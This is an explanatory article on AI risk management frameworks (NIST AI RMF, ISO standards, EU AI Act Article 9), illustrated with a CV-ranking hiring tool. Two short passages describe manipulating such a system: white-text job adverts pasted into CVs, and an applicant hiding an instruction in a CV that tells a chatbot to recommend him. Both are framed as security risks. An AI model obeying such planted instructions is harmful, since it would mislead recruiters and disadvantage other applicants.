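# Risk management frameworks for AI systems

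## What an AI risk management framework is

An AI risk management framework is a written method for finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an organisation's artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. It lists questions to settle about a system, people to consult and records to keep, from the first design until the system goes out of service. A leading example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or AI RMF, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a given set of objectives, including spam filters and chatbots. The AI RMF is voluntary, and organisations of any size and in any sector may use it.

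The example from here on is a tool that ranks job applicants. A software company trains a model on the CVs of people its clients hired and the ratings their managers later gave them. A supermarket chain buys a licence. When 2,000 people apply for 40 jobs, the tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 and ranks them, and the chain's recruiters look at the top 200. The software company is the developer because it builds the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer because it puts the system to use. A chain that built its own tool would be both. The recruiters are the tool's users. The applicants don't count as users, although the tool affects them most.

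### The basic terms

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Suppose the chain receives 20,000 applications a year and the tool misreads one CV in a hundred, misjudging 200 people. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that a faulty update scrambles the ranking of 2,000 applicants. Multiplying probability by size gives 200 people a year for both risks. However, NIST does not require multiplication, and a manager who fears a scandal could reasonably put the faulty update first.

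The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines risk differently. Its general standard, *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, describes risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. When a capable applicant loses a job because the tool ranks her 1,500th, the supermarket can still fill its vacancies and meet its targets. NIST counts her loss as a harm because it includes negative impacts on individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as on organisations. Under ISO's definition, her loss counts only if it affects something the chain has set out to achieve. ISO reduces this difference, but doesn't eliminate it, by asking organisations to consider their obligations and the views of everyone their decisions affect.

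The same gap appears whenever a company adds AI to its general list of business risks. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) describes a draft guide that places "super intelligence" (SI) alongside cybersecurity and privacy. US agencies adopted that term in autumn 2026 for what they had called AI. Under the draft, organisations should express all of these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. Unless fair hiring is part of the mission, harm to the rejected applicant is counted only as a possible lawsuit or bad publicity.

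A system has harmful bias when it systematically treats or serves some people differently in a way that harms them. NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, each of which can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If managers at the developer's client firms habitually gave women lower ratings, the model learns to predict lower ratings for women. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as training records that include hardly anyone over 55. Human-cognitive bias arises in how people interpret the output, as when a recruiter treats scores of 71 and 69 as a real difference between two people. Reducing harmful bias does not by itself make a tool fair. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across groups but that people with disabilities still cannot use.

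Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims. The supermarket might accept a tool that overlooks one good shelf-stacker in ten, while a hospital shortlisting surgeons might refuse a tool that overlooks one good candidate in a hundred. NIST doesn't prescribe a level. It points organisations to any law or sector rules that apply and, where there are none, leaves them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Its one outer limit is that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage the risk.

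An impact assessment is a documented study, done before or during a system's use, of whom the system may affect and how. The chain might run last year's applications through the tool and compare the scores of men and women, ask a disability organisation to try the online form, and record how an applicant can contest a ranking. NIST expects engineers, lawyers and people who know the social setting to take part.

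### The cycle from ISO 31000

ISO 31000 sets out a cycle for managing any kind of risk, and NIST built on it and copied ISO's definition of risk management word for word. The cycle begins with context, where the organisation decides which activity it is examining and sets its risk criteria: how it will measure likelihood and consequences, how it will combine several risks, and how much risk it will take. For the supermarket, this means deciding what gap between the scores of different groups would be too large. ISO wants the criteria in place at the start, though it allows later revision. The order matters because someone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always pick one that the tool passes.

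Next the organisation identifies what could go wrong, whether or not it controls the source. The chain's list might include misread CVs, a skewed training set, recruiters who read only the score, and a developer that goes bankrupt. Staff then analyse each risk by estimating how likely the event is, how bad it would be, how well existing controls work and how confident they are in these estimates. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. The estimates may use numbers, words or both. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is most problematic when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases.

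Evaluating a risk means comparing the analysis with the criteria and deciding what to do. ISO says the decision could be to do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. The last option, which is easy to overlook, could lead the chain to conclude that it does not need a ranking at all for 40 shop jobs.

Treatment means choosing and carrying out a response to a risk. An organisation can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely, reduce its consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly keep it. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. The chain could ask the developer to stop using postcodes, or have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs. It could also demand that the developer pay any damages, which would protect the chain but not help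 the applicants. After treating a risk, the organisation checks whether the treatment worked and decides whether it can accept the remaining, or residual, risk. If not, it treats the risk again. Treatments can also introduce new risks, such as the biases of the recruiters who read the sample.

At every stage, the organisation monitors and reviews the process and consults the people concerned. It also records and reports what it finds. ISO notes that the process is usually presented as a sequence but is iterative in practice.

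### Why AI strains the cycle

The cycle works best when a risk stays stable long enough to measure and the organisation can inspect the system that poses it. AI systems often meet neither condition. Their behaviour can shift even when nobody has changed the code. The hiring tool learned from CVs that applicants wrote themselves; if most applicants now use a chatbot, the phrases that once distinguished a careful worker no longer do. NIST warns that training data can go stale in this way, that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software, and that a risk can lie dormant at one stage and grow later. A risk analysis may be wrong within months, so monitoring matters more than it would for a warehouse roof, for example. On the security side, NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a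 model of continuous monitoring and updating.

Opacity makes an AI system's risks harder to analyze. The chain can see that an applicant scored 43 but may be unable to find out why, so it cannot tell whether the cause affects ten other people or ten thousand. NIST attributes this opacity partly to missing documentation, but also to the nature of the models and to uncertainty inherent in AI systems, which better documentation would not fix.

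When a component comes from someone else, its developer doesn't know the shops and the chain doesn't know the training data. NIST points out that the two may measure risk differently, that the developer may not disclose its methods, and that a deployer may not realise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. The division of responsibilities is still partly unsettled. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST said in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) that its future work would include clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong.

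The people an AI system puts at risk are often not its users, which makes the risks harder to identify. When ordinary software fails, customers complain to the vendor. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool ranked her, so the organizations that supply and use the tool can receive no complaints even if it does a good deal of harm.

Measurement may be the hardest of these problems. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Existing measures can be too simple, miss differences between groups, or be gamed, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Sometimes the correct answer does not exist or nobody has it. For example, nobody learns how the 1,800 applicants below the cut would have done the job, so nobody can directly count the good ones the tool turned away. A fair comparison would be with the recruiters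 the tool replaces, but their error rate is unknown for the same reason. NIST concludes that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. It also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the question of tolerance remains unresolved.

### Three kinds of instrument

Organisations receive such advice through three kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in the consequences of ignoring them. An organisation that ignores a voluntary framework, such as the AI RMF, faces no direct consequences. Users may select the parts that suit them, and NIST stresses that the actions in it are not a checklist. ISO 31000 is called a standard but also belongs in this group, because ISO offers it as guidance and rules out its use for certification.

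A management system standard sets requirements for an organisation's policies and processes, and an outside body can audit the organisation and certify that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. Customers may ask for the certificate, which gives a company a commercial reason to comply. The auditor certifies how the organisation works, not how well each AI system performs, so a certified supermarket can still have a hiring tool that ranks applicants badly.

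Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties on organisations, and authorities can punish those that fail to comply.

A voluntary framework can become compulsory without a change of wording. *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Lieu, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposed to make the AI RMF compulsory for federal agencies. Supervision can have a similar effect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, wrote a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate how banks use SI. The OCC's examples of SI are credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, so the term does not imply greater-than-human intelligence. A bank that knows what examiners will look for has a strong reason to prepare for it, whatever the framework's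 formal status.

### Where the AI RMF came from

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Because Congress specified that the framework be voluntary, NIST could not have made it binding. The framework had to include methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks, along with case studies and common definitions of terms such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias. Congress also barred NIST from requiring any specific technology product.

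NIST began developing the framework with a formal request for information, then held three workshops and published a concept paper. It released drafts for comment on 17 March and 18 August 2022. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, development took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, just over three weeks after the two-year deadline. The framework groups risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and sets out seven characteristics of trustworthiness for assessing systems.

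The text reflects a consensus among 240 organisations, but it is still subject to politics. In a notice above the online *Executive Summary*, NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. NIST's diagram of the draft shows the same four functions as version 1.0, the only version that organisations have had time to use.

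In 2023, NIST left the evaluation of its framework's effectiveness to future activities, so evidence on whether such frameworks work has to come from several kinds of source. The texts of frameworks, standards and laws show what organisations should do, but not whether they do it. Theory can prove that certain goals are impossible for anyone to achieve, provided its assumptions fit the case. Experiments can isolate the effect of a guideline or tool by giving it to some people and not others, though usually on tasks simpler than real work. Auditors examine systems in use and can find, for example, that a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, but they can seldom tell whether a framework would have prevented this. Surveys count the organisations that report having adopted a framework, and respondents have reasons to overstate adoption. Case reports give the most detail on how one organisation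 manages risk, but they are often written by people who did the work themselves.

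## What the NIST framework asks organisations to do

The AI RMF has two parts. In Part 1, NIST explains what is distinctive about AI risk and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Part 2 contains the Core, a structured list of what an organisation should have in place. It also includes a short chapter on adapting that list to particular uses.

### From functions down to actions

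The Core splits each of the four functions into categories, and each category into subcategories. A subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, an outcome the organisation should achieve. Under Govern 1.6, for example, the organisation should have a way to inventory its AI systems and fund it according to its risk priorities. The organisation can choose whether to use a spreadsheet or buy special software for this.

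| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training and culture across the organisation |
| Map | 5 | 18 | One system's purpose, setting, components and likely effects |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests and monitoring of that system |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decisions about the system, responses to its risks, and repair |
| Total | 19 | 72 | |

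Measure 2, the category that covers testing for the trustworthiness characteristics, contains 13 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The Manage function, which asks the organisation to act on what it found, has the fewest subcategories of any function.

NIST suggests practical actions for reaching each subcategory's outcome in a separate online document, the Playbook. It planned to update the Playbook often and to review comments on it twice a year. Although the Playbook reads more like instructions than the rest of the framework does, it is also voluntary, and users can pick the suggestions they like. An organisation may also choose among the categories and subcategories, so it could leave out the subcategory on bias and still truthfully report that it uses the AI RMF.

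Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage, going back whenever something changes. This process closely resembles the ISO 31000 cycle. Map covers roughly what ISO calls context and identification, Measure covers analysis, and Manage covers evaluation and treatment.

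### The seven characteristics

NIST judges a system by its validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST borrows many of its definitions of these terms from ISO standards, and several are narrower than everyday usage.

Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". Evidence that a tool predicts the performance of warehouse staff therefore does not validate it for cashiers. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, so the same CV shouldn't score 43 on Monday and 60 on Friday. NIST adds accuracy, or closeness to the true values, and robustness, the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances.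 It asks developers to report accuracy together with a realistic test set and details of the method, and suggests breaking results down by segments of the data.

Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Safety is vital for a surgical robot but nearly irrelevant to a tool that ranks CVs. Security does matter for the CV tool, because an applicant might paste the whole job advert into a CV in white text that the software reads but recruiters can't see. NIST lists such manipulated inputs among the common security concerns, along with poisoned training data and stolen models. It treats resilience, the ability to return to normal after something unexpected, as one part of security.

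NIST distinguishes between transparency, which concerns what happened, explainability, which concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it did and what the output means to the user. If a retail chain uses software to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant who learns this has some transparency. An engineer who can show that the model lowers scores for gaps in employment has an explanation. The recruiter still needs to know what a score of 43 means for a shelf-stacking job. Accountability depends on transparency, because people can't hold the chain responsible for a ranking they don't know about.

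Privacy covers the norms that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, including their control over facts about themselves. NIST counts inference as a privacy risk, so software can breach privacy without leaking any data. For example, a model might infer from a two-year gap in an applicant's work history that they had been ill. NIST does not choose a definition of fairness, noting that perceptions of it differ between cultures and applications.

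In NIST's diagram, validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, and NIST calls them a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Suppose the developer sold software that gave each applicant a random number. It would store no personal data, anyone could understand it, and over many applicants it would favour no group. But the ranking would be useless, because it wouldn't help the recruiters judge who can do the job. Accountability and transparency appear in a vertical box beside the rest because they relate to all of them. Outsiders will struggle to establish that an opaque system is accurate and fair, even if it is.

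The characteristics can conflict. NIST mentions tension between accuracy and interpretability, between interpretability and privacy, and between accuracy and robustness. It also notes that when data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. Suppose the chain protects applicants' privacy by never reporting figures for groups of fewer than ten, and nine applicants disclosed a disability. It then can't report how the tool treats them, which could hide discrimination, but dropping the rule would compromise their privacy.

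NIST leaves organisations to resolve such conflicts themselves. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but in NIST's view the choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also writes that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with allowing trade-offs, because any trade-off weakens something. The most natural reading is that an organisation may make trade-offs within limits but can't offset a serious failure in one characteristic with excellence in another. This fits NIST's description of a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable, though NIST doesn't say where the limits lie.

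### The hiring tool's way through the functions

The supermarket chain begins with Govern, before it looks at any particular product. The main document it produces is an AI policy. Under Govern 1.1, its lawyers record which laws apply, starting with employment discrimination law. Govern 2.3 makes executives, including the head of personnel, responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern 3.2 covers the division of work between people and AI systems. The policy might require recruiters to open a candidate's CV before rejecting them, and allow recruiters to overrule a score.

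Three other parts of Govern bear on harm to applicants. Under Govern 3.1, a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and experience should take part in decisions. NIST expects such a team to state its assumptions aloud and notice more problems, but cites no study for this. Under Govern 5.1, the chain should collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, which could include job centres and disability organisations. Under Govern 6.2, it should have a fallback in case a high-risk supplier's system fails, so it needs recruiters who can go back to reading applications if an update scrambles the ranking.

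Map produces something close to an impact assessment of the tool. Under Map 1.1, the chain writes down what the tool is for, who will use it, where, and what good or harm it might do. Under Map 1.5, it records its risk tolerance. For example, it might decide that applicants over 50 should reach the top 200 at no less than half the rate of younger ones. This is a crude measure of fairness, and researchers have proposed many others. Map 2.2 covers the tool's limits and how people will oversee its output.

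Map 2.3 may be the most important subcategory for bias. It covers whether the data are representative and suitable, and it includes "construct validation", which means checking whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The tool predicts the ratings that managers gave past employees, but the chain wants to know who will work well. If managers marked down people who left early to collect their children, the tool could predict the ratings very accurately and still be wrong about how well people work. Later tests against the same ratings would not reveal the error.

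Under Map 3.2, the chain considers the losses that errors could cause, including those that can't be measured in money. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and comments from outsiders. Once Map is complete, NIST expects the organisation to know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Stopping is cheapest at this point because the chain hasn't signed a contract. It may decide that for 40 shop jobs it would rather interview applicants in the order they applied.

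If the chain goes ahead, it starts the Measure function with a test plan. Under Measure 1.1 it chooses methods for measuring the risks on its list, starting with the most significant, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. That record is valuable but easy to skip, and it should include the good applicants whom the tool ranks too low to be hired, since the chain will never see them work. Measure 1.3 brings in assessors from inside or outside the organisation who were not front-line developers of the system. Measure 2.5 requires the chain to show that the tool is valid and reliable and to document how far the results generalise.

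The subcategory on bias, Measure 2.11, asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, "as identified in the MAP function", and document the results. The chain runs 2,000 past applications through the tool, 1,700 from people under 50 and 300 from people over 50. The tool places 12 of the older applicants in the top 200, or one in 25, and 188 of the younger ones, or about one in nine. The older applicants' rate is a little over a third of the younger ones', so the tool fails the chain's own test.

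It fails only because someone thought of age during Map. If the list had named only sex and ethnicity, the chain could have completed Measure 2.11 without comparing older applicants with younger ones. NIST ties the subcategories on security, transparency and privacy to Map in the same way, so anything the team misses early on tends to be missed later too. Measure 3, which covers tracking unanticipated risks, is a partial remedy. Under Measure 3.3, the organisation sets up ways for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes, and uses what it learns in its evaluation. A run of appeals from people in their fifties would add age to the list, provided the applicants knew there was something to appeal.

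Manage begins with a formal decision, under Manage 1.1, on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The chain could reject the system or treat the risk. If it treats the risk, it writes a response plan under Manage 1.3, for which NIST lists four options: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. Suppose the developer finds that the model penalises early graduation dates and removes them. On a second run, 24 older applicants and 176 younger ones reach the top 200. The older group's rate is now about three quarters of the younger group's, and the chain signs. Manage 2.1 also requires the chain to consider alternatives that don't use AI, a useful comparison that a software vendor is unlikely to suggest.

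Manage 1.4 asks organisations to document the risks that remain after treatment. The wording covers risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", which here means the supermarket chain and its recruiters but not the applicants. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in the document that residual risk also falls on affected individuals and communities, so the omission looks like loose drafting rather than a deliberate choice. However, a company that followed the subcategory to the letter would not document the remaining risk to the people its system ranks.

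After launch, the chain follows a monitoring plan that includes appeals, overrides and incident response (Manage 4.1), and it tells affected communities about errors (Manage 4.3). Under Manage 2.4, someone must have both the means and the assigned responsibility to override, disconnect or switch off a system whose performance or results no longer match its intended use. In practice, the chain needs a named person, a phone number and an agreed trigger. If the share of older applicants in the top 200 halves in March, that person should be able to turn the ranking off without waiting for a board meeting.

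### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every judgement in that account depended on a figure the chain chose for itself. NIST sets no risk tolerance and leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement. If a rival chain had written "at least a quarter" under Map 1.5 instead of "at least half", it would have accepted the tool after the first test. Both chains would have followed the AI RMF correctly, unless a law set a stricter limit.

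NIST has good reasons not to set a threshold for acceptable risk. The framework covers both spam filters and surgical robots, and no single error rate suits both. NIST says that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and application, and will probably change as systems and norms do. Sector rules take precedence where they exist, so the lack of a NIST threshold also leaves room for medical or banking regulators who know their fields better. There is also no agreement on how to measure most of these risks, so two competent teams might get different results when checking the same system against an official threshold. NIST also argues that trying to eliminate risk can be counterproductive, because it draws effort away from the worst problems.

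The objection is that an organisation can approve its own risk. Readiness to bear risk is a sound guide when the party deciding also bears the consequences, as when a company gambles its own money. But the supermarket chain gets the savings from automated ranking, while applicants bear most of the consequences of its errors. Asking how much risk the chain is ready to bear is therefore the wrong question, or at least an incomplete one.

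An organisation's risk tolerance determines how much risk it accepts and, under Govern 1.3, how much risk management a system gets. Under Measure 1.3, the organisation consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation with a high tolerance can therefore accept more harm, look less hard for it and consult fewer of the people who might object, which weakens the checks that could expose a badly chosen tolerance.

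NIST writes that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders. It also wants organisations to write down their risk tolerances, which is a modest safeguard. A judge, journalist or new chief executive who reads "at least a quarter" can ask who chose that figure and why, but only if they see the document, and nothing in the AI RMF requires the chain to publish it.

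Others have gone further towards fixed risk levels. The OCC's framework for bank examiners includes a method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, with a definition of each tier. The OCC labels both as illustrative, but they give government examiners a standard to compare with the bank's own judgement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for the most capable AI models. It objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, NIST would work with national laboratories and security and health agencies to set hazard levels, each with required safeguards, and independent examiners would check them.

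That scale is modelled on the US government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The analogy is more convincing for the dangers named in the proposal (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) than for hiring. People broadly agree on what a release of plutonium is and that it is bad, but they disagree about what a fair shortlist is, and that disagreement would have to be settled before a national hazard scale could rank anything. A threshold for one use in one sector, written by someone other than the companies it binds, is more realistic. It would answer most of the objection without rating spam filters and surgical robots on the same scale. NIST has left a place for sector-specific guidance in its profiles, but so far it hasn't used them to set limits.

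The same openness affects how the AI RMF can be evaluated. In 2023 NIST promised to work with others to develop metrics and goals for measuring the framework's effectiveness, including ways to assess "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of systems. Meanwhile, it encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk. The nine benefits it listed for users all concern the organisation. They include clearer processes, better awareness of trade-offs, explicit decisions on whether to deploy, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. An evaluation based on this list would count the framework as a success if the chain achieved all nine, even if the tool still turned away the same capable people.

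### Profiles

A profile is a version of a framework fitted to one sector, technology or use. NIST mentions a hiring profile as a possible example. An organisation can also write a current profile, which records how it manages AI risk today, and a target profile, which records what it wants to achieve, and then plan work to close the gap between them. The supermarket's current profile might record that nobody compares applicants' scores by age, and its target profile might call for a comparison every quarter. The supermarket would then need an analyst, the applicants' ages and a lawful reason to hold them. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or activities found in many industries, such as large language models or procurement. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these profiles.

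NIST published its own profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in July 2024. An unsigned summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the 12 risks for which the profile adds actions to the Core. Some concern what a model might produce or help people do: violent or hateful content, obscene material, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others are ordinary risks in a new form, such as data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The list also includes information integrity, how people and AI systems work together, the supply chain behind a model, and confabulation, in which a model confidently presents something false.

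The profile would become relevant if the developer replaced its scoring model with a chatbot that reads each CV and writes a paragraph about the applicant. The chatbot might confabulate, for example by crediting someone with a forklift licence she doesn't have. An applicant could hide an instruction in the CV telling the model to recommend him, a security problem the old scoring model did not have because it could not follow instructions. Recruiters may well trust a fluent paragraph more than a bare number. The profile adds specific actions for such risks but still does not set how much risk is acceptable. NIST says the profile is meant to help organisations choose the actions that best fit their goals and priorities.

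Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a firmer line on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Barrett, Newman and colleagues published version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* in January 2025. They wrote it mainly for the developers of the largest models, reasoning that a flaw in such a model passes into every product built on it and that deployers can do little to fix it. The supermarket chain, for example, couldn't retrain a leading language model. At Map 1.5, where NIST asks organisations to determine and record their risk tolerances, the Berkeley profile asks developers to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. The developer still picks the threshold, so the objection about self-approval stands, but a company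 that has set its threshold in advance will find it harder to change later.

The newest of the three is still a plan. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, aimed at operators of energy, healthcare, transport and other essential systems (AlgeriaTech, 2026). Safety would matter far more here than in hiring. A model that balances an electricity grid can endanger lives within minutes. The remedy in Manage 2.4 is to switch it off, but that may also be dangerous if the operators no longer know how to run the grid by hand. Many of these operators already have safety regulators and established limits on failure, so a profile could adopt existing numerical thresholds instead of setting new ones.

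Other bodies can write profiles too. The US State Department published one on AI and human rights, which NIST listed on its framework page in January 2025. It is meant to help governments, companies and civil society use AI in ways consistent with international human rights. Unlike the Core, it therefore includes a standard that the organisation did not choose for itself.

### The revision

NIST intended the AI RMF to change. In 2023 it planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028 at the latest, and adopted version numbers whose first digit changes only for major revisions. Before that review was due, the White House's AI Action Plan, dated 23 July 2025 in the notice above the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), ordered the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

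The effect on the Core depends on how literally NIST takes the order. The Core never uses the words "misinformation" or "climate change". Its closest reference to the climate is Measure 2.12, under which organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running a model. The order could affect the generative AI profile more, since information integrity and environmental impacts are two of the profile's 12 risks, but the profile is a separate document and the order, as NIST reports it, concerns the AI RMF.

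Diversity, equity and inclusion are different because the phrase is part of the Core's structure. An entire category, Govern 3, gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Deleting Govern 3 would also remove Govern 3.2, which covers the division of roles between people and AI rather than the make-up of the workforce. Measure 2.11, the subcategory on testing for bias, could stay unchanged, since it refers only to fairness and bias. The supermarket's applicants would be more likely to lose out earlier, during mapping. If nobody on the mapping team has ever filled in a form with a screen reader, the team may never list the risk to applicants who use one, and Measure 2.11 covers only risks identified in Map.

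NIST's December 2026 draft, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, keeps the names of the four functions, but under NIST's numbering rule the change from 1.0 to 2.0 marks a major revision. The function names show little of its extent, because the wording on bias and tolerance is two levels below them. Organisations that want to comment on the treatment of bias can start by checking what has become of Govern 3, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.11. For the dispute over self-approved risk, they can check Map 1.5 and the clause in Measure 1.3 that lets an organisation choose whom to consult based on its own risk tolerance.

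## International standards and laws that require AI risk management

The AI RMF lets an organisation set its own limit on risk and check its own work. Standards can add an outside auditor, and laws can add an authority that can demand evidence and punish failures. Most of these standards and laws still let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, but some make a bad decision much harder to defend.

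### What the ISO/IEC standards add

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the equivalent body for electrical technology. Of these standards, ISO/IEC 23894 is the closest to the AI RMF. It gives guidance on applying the ISO 31000 cycle to AI, so a company that already uses ISO 31000 for risks such as fire and fraud can add its AI systems to the same process. The standard sets no limit on risk, and organisations can't be certified against it, so using it doesn't provide an outside check.

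Outside bodies can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), clauses 4 to 10 contain requirements for the management system, arranged as a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The paper adds that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits.

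Suppose the software company behind the supermarket's hiring tool wants a certificate. It defines which of its activities the management system covers, writes an AI policy, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It draws up a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies any it leaves out. An auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that the company does what it has written down. If the policy calls for a bias test before every release, the auditor can ask for the report on the March release. If there isn't one, the company has to correct this failure in order to get or keep its certificate.

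ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark for accuracy or for the gap between older and younger applicants. The auditor does not run 2,000 CVs through the tool because there would be nothing to compare the results with. If the company set itself a lenient enough limit, the tool that failed the supermarket's test would pass, and the auditor would find a limit, a test and a signed record, all in order. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

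Certifying a process is useful because the company may update its model every month, which would make a certificate for one version out of date. A working process should also catch problems in later versions. Certification also makes it harder to choose only convenient controls, because the company has to justify leaving any out to an auditor who may object. However, the company pays the auditor, and the certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope. The supermarket should read the scope and the Statement of Applicability before relying on the certificate, since it might cover a different product.

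According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess an AI system's impact where the system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed guidance on how to do this. In an impact assessment, unlike under ISO 31000, a rejected applicant's loss counts in its own right, though the organisation still decides what to do about it.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

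The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, although many of its duties start later. It bans some practices and places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Dhiman stresses that this classification depends on a system's intended purpose rather than its measured risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit scoring, so a hiring tool sold in the EU is high-risk even if it proves fairer in tests than the recruiters it replaces. Articles 9 and 10 apply mainly to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider".

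Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, lists four steps.

The provider begins by identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, so harm to applicants counts whether or not it also harms the provider. A team that forgets about age during Map can still complete NIST's bias test, but Article 9 would require the team to consider age because anyone building a hiring tool could foresee age discrimination.

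Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A recruiter might ignore the instruction to read applicants' CVs and reject people on their scores alone. A shop manager might run the tool on current staff to decide who to make redundant. The provider can't dismiss such cases as the customer's fault if it could reasonably have expected them.

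The provider also evaluates other risks identified through monitoring after the system goes on sale. Finally, it adopts measures to deal with the risks, which it must remove or reduce through the system's design as far as technically feasible. It controls the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual therefore cannot replace a feasible design change. For example, if the model gives applicants lower scores for early graduation dates, the provider should remove the dates rather than tell recruiters to be careful.

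The fourth step is better read as including misuse. It refers only to risks identified under intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks from all the steps.

Article 9 excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if every supermarket in a town bought the same hiring tool, an applicant whom it misjudged might be turned down everywhere. Arguably, no single provider can remove this risk through design, so Article 9 would not cover it even though it is serious.

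### Residual risk and testing

After these measures, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this or set a numerical threshold. In practice the provider judges first, so the objection to providers approving their own risk is still partly valid.

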